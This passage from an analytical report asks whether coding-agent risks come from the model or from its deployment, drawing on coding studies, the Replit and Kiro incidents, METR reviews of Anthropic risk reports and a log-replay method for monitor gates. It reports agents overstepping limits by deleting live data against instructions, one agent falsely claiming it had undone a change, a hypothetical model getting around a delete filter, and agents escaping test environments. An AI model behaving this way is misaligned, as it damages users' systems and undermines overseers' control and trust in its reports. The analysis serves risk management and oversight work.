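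In the worked case, a codebook rule could raise kappa from 0.40 to 1.00 without changing either assessor's opinion. Suppose the 30 disputed risks all resemble the deletion risk, and both assessors think that the model and the deployment each contribute. If the codebook tells them to choose "deployment" whenever both apply, they will agree on all 100 risks, with 40 under the model and 60 under the deployment. If it tells them to choose "model" instead, they will also agree on every risk, but 70 will be under the model. The share of risks attributed to models would therefore be 40% or 70% depending on the rule, and a reader could not detect this from kappa, which would be 1.00 in both cases.

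A tie-break rule is still reasonable when someone needs a single answer, for example to decide which team handles a report first. It does harm when people later treat the resulting counts as evidence about where risks come from. Existing studies offer several ways to preserve the uncertainty:

- *Allow several labels.* Wang and colleagues let coders assign every failure type that the reports supported, and measured agreement on each type separately. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 types, so reliable coding doesn't require categories that exclude each other.
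- *Allow labels in between.* Choudhuri and colleagues gave about 8% of answers a label between two levels, such as 3–4 for a developer who wanted AI to act but mentioned neither approval nor a veto. They kept these as ranges in their main statistical model. For the simple percentages, however, they moved each one to the lower level, so their finding that 26% of answers accepted AI acting without required approval leaves out the unclear cases.
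- *Record how sure the coder is.* One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database marks each label as "known" or "potential" and keeps the annotator's reasons, as Paeth and colleagues describe. Later editors can upgrade a label when new facts emerge.

For the deletion risk, an assessor could mark both "model" and "deployment". If the only source were a news report that mentioned automatic approval but not the wording of the programmer's request, the assessor would mark the deployment label as known and the model label as potential.

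### Agreement on level and agreement on location

All these figures are about the level of autonomy, meaning how independently a system acts or how much independence people would accept. They don't cover whether a risk belongs to the model or the deployment. Two assessors could both give the coding agent the highest level of autonomy and still classify the deletion risk differently. One might assign it to the model because the model misread the request, and the other to the deployment because the company had switched on automatic approval.

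The studies couldn't have measured whether people agree on where autonomy belongs, in the model or in the deployment, because their designs fixed the answer in advance. Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as a property that people set at deployment. CSET's respondents classified whole systems and had no option to attribute autonomy to the model. The Microsoft developers described what they would permit, which is close to the definition of granted autonomy.

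No published study appears to have measured how consistently people attribute autonomy to the model or to its deployment. The closest work, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), proposes a scheme for reporting attacks on AI systems. The scheme uses a definition that separates the model from the larger system, so a report can show whether an attack exploited the model alone. Bieringer and colleagues find that different coders consistently identify similar topics in incidents, but that ChatGPT is of limited use for tagging them automatically. The coders' consistency is encouraging, but people who agree on the topics of a security incident may still disagree about whether its source was the model or the deployment. An attack also often exploits a specific weakness that investigators can find, whereas the deletion accident involved no attacker and had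 causes in both the model and the deployment.

The MIT repository doesn't appear to report inter-coder agreement for its labels either. Rao and colleagues provide an indirect check. They had GPT-4o reclassify the repository's risks into its seven domains, and 83% of the labels matched the human ones. They judged that many of the mismatches weren't clear errors, because the domains overlap. But this is little evidence of whether people consistently place autonomy in the model or the deployment, because the comparison is between a language model and human coders, and the repository has no field for model or deployment.

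There are two reasons to expect coders to agree less on location than on level. First, a coder can often see from a report whether a person was involved, but has to imagine a different model or different settings to judge where the risk came from. Second, the deletion risk passes both placement tests, so a coder limited to one category has no principled way to choose. Asking separate yes-or-no questions about the model and the deployment would remove the second problem and might legitimately raise agreement.

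A study could test this with coders who had no part in writing the definitions. Half would read ordinary incident reports, and the other half would also get the system's permissions, its approval rules and test results for the model. Within each half, some would have to choose one category and others would answer the two questions separately. If the extra documents raised agreement, the main obstacle would be missing information, and incident databases could start collecting it. If coders with all the documents still disagreed, the categories would need revision. The researchers should report kappa as calculated before the coders discuss their disagreements. They should also publish the full table of answers so readers can see whether the disputed risks are scattered or, like the deletion risk, mostly involve both the model and the deployment.

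## How misplacing autonomy distorts mitigation plans

Disagreement about which category the deletion risk belongs in can leave the software company with two different plans for the same accident. A wrong category can affect the whole plan because the category suggests what to change, which usually determines who makes the change, how they test it and when someone next reviews the risk.

### From category to plan

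For the coding agent, the two plans might look like this:

| | Risk filed under the model | Risk filed under the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What to change | Training, refusals, or whether to release the model at all | Permissions, approval rules, sandboxing, or rollback (restoring an earlier state) |
| Who changes it | Model developer | Software company |
| How to test it | Give the new model many clean-up requests and count the wrong commands | Try to delete test records with the agent's credentials, then try to restore them |
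| When to review it | When the developer releases a new version | When the company adds a tool, a permission or a group of users |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Under each plan, only one kind of change prompts a review, so the other kind can happen without anyone reopening the entry.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, sort mitigations similarly, by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider ecosystem. They also name who should work on each unsolved problem. They name developers' research teams and outside researchers for making a model reliably forget dangerous knowledge, and add downstream deployers for keeping guardrails up to date. They caution that monitoring mostly detects problems and reduces risk only if it prompts a timely response, such as human review or a rollback. For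 example, a programmer who reads the coding agent's log the next morning is too late to prevent the loss of the records.

Safety standards for physical products rank mitigations by how well they are likely to hold up. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions, while a safe design tends to stay safe. Ziosi and colleagues follow this order as far as they can, starting with the data and the model and moving outward.

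The evidence does not show that changing the model is always better than changing its permissions. Attackers can often recover knowledge that developers tried to remove from a model, and one public competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. For the risk that an agent deletes something it shouldn't, removing its permission to delete is the closest option to inherently safe design, and that is a change to the deployment. A reviewer is a guard, and a prompt instruction to "never delete without asking" is similar to a warning label. More careful training lowers the error rate but leaves the agent able to delete.

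### A permission problem filed under the model

Suppose the accident report lists the cause as "the model misread the request". The software company sends the report to the model's developer, who trains the next version on ambiguous requests. The new version misreads half as many, and the software company installs it and closes the entry. But the agent can still delete live records without approval, and the company waited months for the new version when it could have revoked the agent's credential in an afternoon.

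This mistake is tempting because the model's error is often the most visible part of an accident. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. In one case, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live system by adding new code, without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

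Without write access to that file, the agent couldn't have made the change, however badly it followed instructions, though it is still reasonable to blame the model. Making the file read-only would not fix the false report, which is a separate problem. Training might help with that, and so would a harness that checked the file itself.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity. Users chose which failures to report, so the collection doesn't show how often coding agents go wrong. The researchers also deliberately weighted the collection toward model failures. They left out six agent frameworks because the reports about them mostly concerned tools and local environments, and they removed setup errors from the rest. These exclusions suit a study of model failures, but a company that used the collection to allocate its safety budget would underestimate configuration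 problems. Even so, Al Hasan and Biswas call for stronger permission and rollback mechanisms, along with agents that halt safely when they can't finish a task.

### A capability problem filed under the deployment

Now suppose the report lists "production access without approval". The software company adds a filter that blocks delete commands, confirms it works and closes the entry until someone changes the settings. A year later the developer releases a more resourceful model. When the filter blocks its delete command, the new model replaces the whole table with a shorter copy, which the filter doesn't block. Nobody had reviewed the filter because the settings hadn't changed.

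Ziosi and colleagues list keeping guardrails matched to real risks as an open problem, one that is becoming harder as capabilities and patterns of use change. Outdated guardrails can also block legitimate work.

The agents that got out of test environments in the summer of 2026 set off a public argument of this kind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. The letter called the company's incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position that Anthropic later walked back. A legislator who accepted that explanation would have had good reason to ask about test isolation but little reason to ask why one model continued after recognizing that it had reached real systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a wider split,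 in which AI safety researchers largely see such incidents as alignment failures and security practitioners see them as the result of neglected precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

### The two errors in numbers

A simple formula shows how the two errors affect the number of accidents:

H = N × e × (1 − c)

H is the number of harmful errors a year. N is the number of actions the agent attempts, e is the share that would cause harm if the agent carried them out, and c is the share of those that a reviewer catches. With invented figures for the coding agent:

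| Situation | Actions a year | Error rate | Caught by reviewer | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, no approval | 10,000 | 0.1% | None | 10 |
| Better model, no approval | 10,000 | 0.05% | None | 5 |
| Current model, approval | 10,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 2 |
| Better model, approval | 10,000 | 0.05% | 80% | 1 |
| Better model, more work, no approval | 40,000 | 0.05% | None | 20 |

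A company that classifies the risk as a model problem will switch to a better model and have five harmful errors a year. It would have had two if it had kept the old model and added a reviewer.

In the last row, the company sees that the error rate has halved, treats the risk as solved and gives the agent four times as much work. An entry that tracks only the model would show an improvement, although harmful errors have doubled from 10 to 20. To get back to two without a reviewer, the company would need a model with an error rate of 0.005%, 20 times lower than the current model's. Accepting 20 errors may still be sensible, since the agent does four times the work and makes half as many errors per action, but the company should make that choice knowingly.

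Companies are tempted to drop review because it takes so much time. At one minute per action, approving 10,000 actions a year takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Approving 40,000 takes four months.

Filing the risk under the deployment hides a different problem, which is that the 80% catch rate depends on the mistakes the model makes as well as on the reviewer. If the better model's mistakes are subtler and the reviewer catches only 60% of them, two harmful errors remain, the same as with the old model. If the reviewer comes to trust the new model and catches only 20%, four remain. The company would then have twice as many accidents as it had with the old model, even though its approval rule hadn't changed.

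The formula also counts every error equally, however much harm it causes. Good backups could reduce the harm from losing a database to an hour's interruption, but they wouldn't change any of the numbers in the table.

### Replit and Kiro

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Al Hasan and Biswas cite the case as a sign that agents have a deeper inability to follow instructions and reason about their surroundings, which puts much of the fault in the model. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use what appears to be the same case as an example of a late precaution. Citing Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, they note that Replit separated development databases from production ones only after the deletion.

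These accounts are compatible. The agent disobeyed an instruction, and the platform gave it access to live data during development work. Separating the development and live databases means that similar disobedience should damage only test data. It doesn't make the model more likely to follow instructions, so the same model could still damage live data on a platform that hasn't separated its databases.

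The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is more openly about blame. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro make changes in mid-December. According to The Standard's account of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

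Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It described the interruption as brief and limited to one service, a tool for tracking AWS costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It called the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false". Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo, quoting the Financial Times, reports that the company called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

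One of the newspaper's unnamed sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". The source also blamed the deployment, but for the missing supervision rather than the access controls. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, instead classes the event as a malfunction of the AI system. An AI wrote the entry's summary from news coverage, so the entry adds no independent evidence.

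Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. This is half of a placement test, because it keeps the permissions fixed and changes the actor. The argument supports the claim that the permissions were dangerous, but it doesn't show that Kiro contributed nothing, because a different actor with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair. Gizmodo makes roughly this point in replying that a person could have made the error but didn't. TechRadar reports that AWS never released its internal account of the cause, so outsiders can't run the other half of the test.

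Amazon's remedy matches its diagnosis of "user error". It says it added numerous safeguards but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This seems a good measure, since it should stop a careless engineer as well as a careless agent. Amazon mentions no change to Kiro in its statement, though some of the unnamed safeguards may involve one. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer this diagnosis. Peer review inside Amazon does nothing for those customers. If Kiro deletes and rebuilds too readily, only a change to Kiro or to their own settings would protect them.

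The Replit and Kiro cases show how a diagnosis can shape a remedy, but neither shows that misplacing autonomy led to worse outcomes. Replit's accident came before its change, and Amazon has reported no repeat. Better evidence would be a second accident of the same kind after a company had fixed the wrong thing, or a comparison of similar companies that classified the same risk differently. No such comparison appears to exist, so the evidence is anecdotal for now. Better evidence may also be hard to collect, because only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or corrective action, according to research cited by Ziosi and colleagues.

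### A verdict that depends on limited capability

A correct category can also go out of date. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its argument includes claims about the models and claims about their surroundings. Anthropic considers the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skills to do harm unnoticed) and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. It also argues that if misalignment did exist, safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing would probably prevent a catastrophe, although it calls this only "somewhat likely" for the pervasive, undetected kind.

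In October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

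The review was fairly lightweight, and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change in the process.

How long the verdict lasts depends on METR's reasons for it. If the risk were low because of good safeguards, a developer could keep them for the next model and check that they still worked. If it were low because of good alignment training, the developer could repeat the training, though with less certainty about the result. But developers build each new model to be more capable than the last, so a verdict that depends on limited capability loses its main support with every major release.

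This was already happening when the review came out on October 20. By then METR had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, which means that nobody can apply the August report's verdict to Mythos 5.2 without a new assessment. METR's finding doesn't show that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is high. It also doesn't show how far Mythos 5.2 is ahead of the two models at the center of the August report, because Fable 5.1 is not one of them.

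One way to handle this is to state in advance which later models an assessment covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier attempt, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and that the same assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. The assessment no longer applies once a model falls outside that scope. But the August report warns that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, so a model that looks only slightly stronger than its predecessor may still need a full assessment.

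Renewing the verdict also requires tests that can still show that a model's capabilities are limited. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research have saturated, so models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

The same post describes a rating that got worse because of the deployment. Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers that screen use of its models had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, and it revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Verdicts that depend on safeguards therefore need review dates too. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code requires a safety margin for such surprises, including later gains in capability and safeguards that people get around, but they find that developers often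 leave it out.

### Reassessing an agent after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, but the software company already has logs of what its agent did. *AGENT-RISK* is a method for determining how much the company can learn from those logs about a change before making it.

Zhao and colleagues use the example of a coding agent whose commands pass through a monitor and a gate. The monitor is a second model that scores how risky each command is. Depending on the score, the gate runs the command, ends the episode (one recorded run of the agent), or refuses the command and lets the agent try something else. To assess a new gate, the company replays each logged episode up to the first step where the new gate would have acted differently. There are three possible results:

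- *The episode agrees.* The new gate would have acted the same way at every step, so the logged outcome still holds.
- *The episode stops.* The new gate would have ended it. No log shows what a stop costs, so the company declares this in advance. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task and keep any harm that came before the stop.
- *The episode continues differently.* The agent would have tried something else after a refusal. The log can't show what, so the company needs similar logged cases, new runs or a worst-case estimate.

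Suppose the company has logs of 1,000 episodes with automatic approval. A proposed gate would not have intervened in 900, including two that caused harm. It would have intervened in the other 100, and in one of those the harm came before the intervention. If the gate ends episodes, the company can expect three harmful episodes per 1,000. If the gate lets the agent try again, any of the other 99 might end in harm, so the number could be anywhere from three to 102.

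Zhao and colleagues found the same difficulty in a test environment where agents ran shell commands. They could not tell from a log of 7,200 episodes whether to adopt either of two gates that let the agent retry. They saved the state of the environment at the point where each gate would have intervened, and reran only the blocked episodes from there. This led to the same decisions as live tests of both gates, with half as many agent calls.

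The logs also have to record when in an episode the harm occurred, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a stop would have come in time. In the experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper bound on harm by as much as 2.5 times. A company therefore has to decide what to record before it knows which changes it will want to make.

The two fields differ in how easily the software company can assess a change from its existing logs. It can often assess a stricter rule this way, provided that the rule simply stops the agent. Loosening a rule is harder to assess, because the logs don't show what the agent would have done after the old rule stopped it. Replacing the model is usually harder still. The company can feed the logged inputs to the new model, but it can assess only the episodes in which the new model makes the same decisions as the old one. If the first decision matches in 30%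 of episodes, the company can assess at most 30% of them from the logs. Longer tasks give the new model more chances to do something different.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the old logs may no longer describe the agent the company is running. The software company should therefore record the exact model version with every episode and, where the provider allows it, choose when to switch. The method also requires that the agent not know about the new gate. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about a gate, their predictions no longer matched the live runs, so even a change that looks like purely a deployment setting can alter the model's behavior.

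Exact replay requires a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input. An automatic filter can meet this condition, but a tired programmer approving commands does not. For human approval, the company would have to measure the catch rate directly, and again after each change of model.
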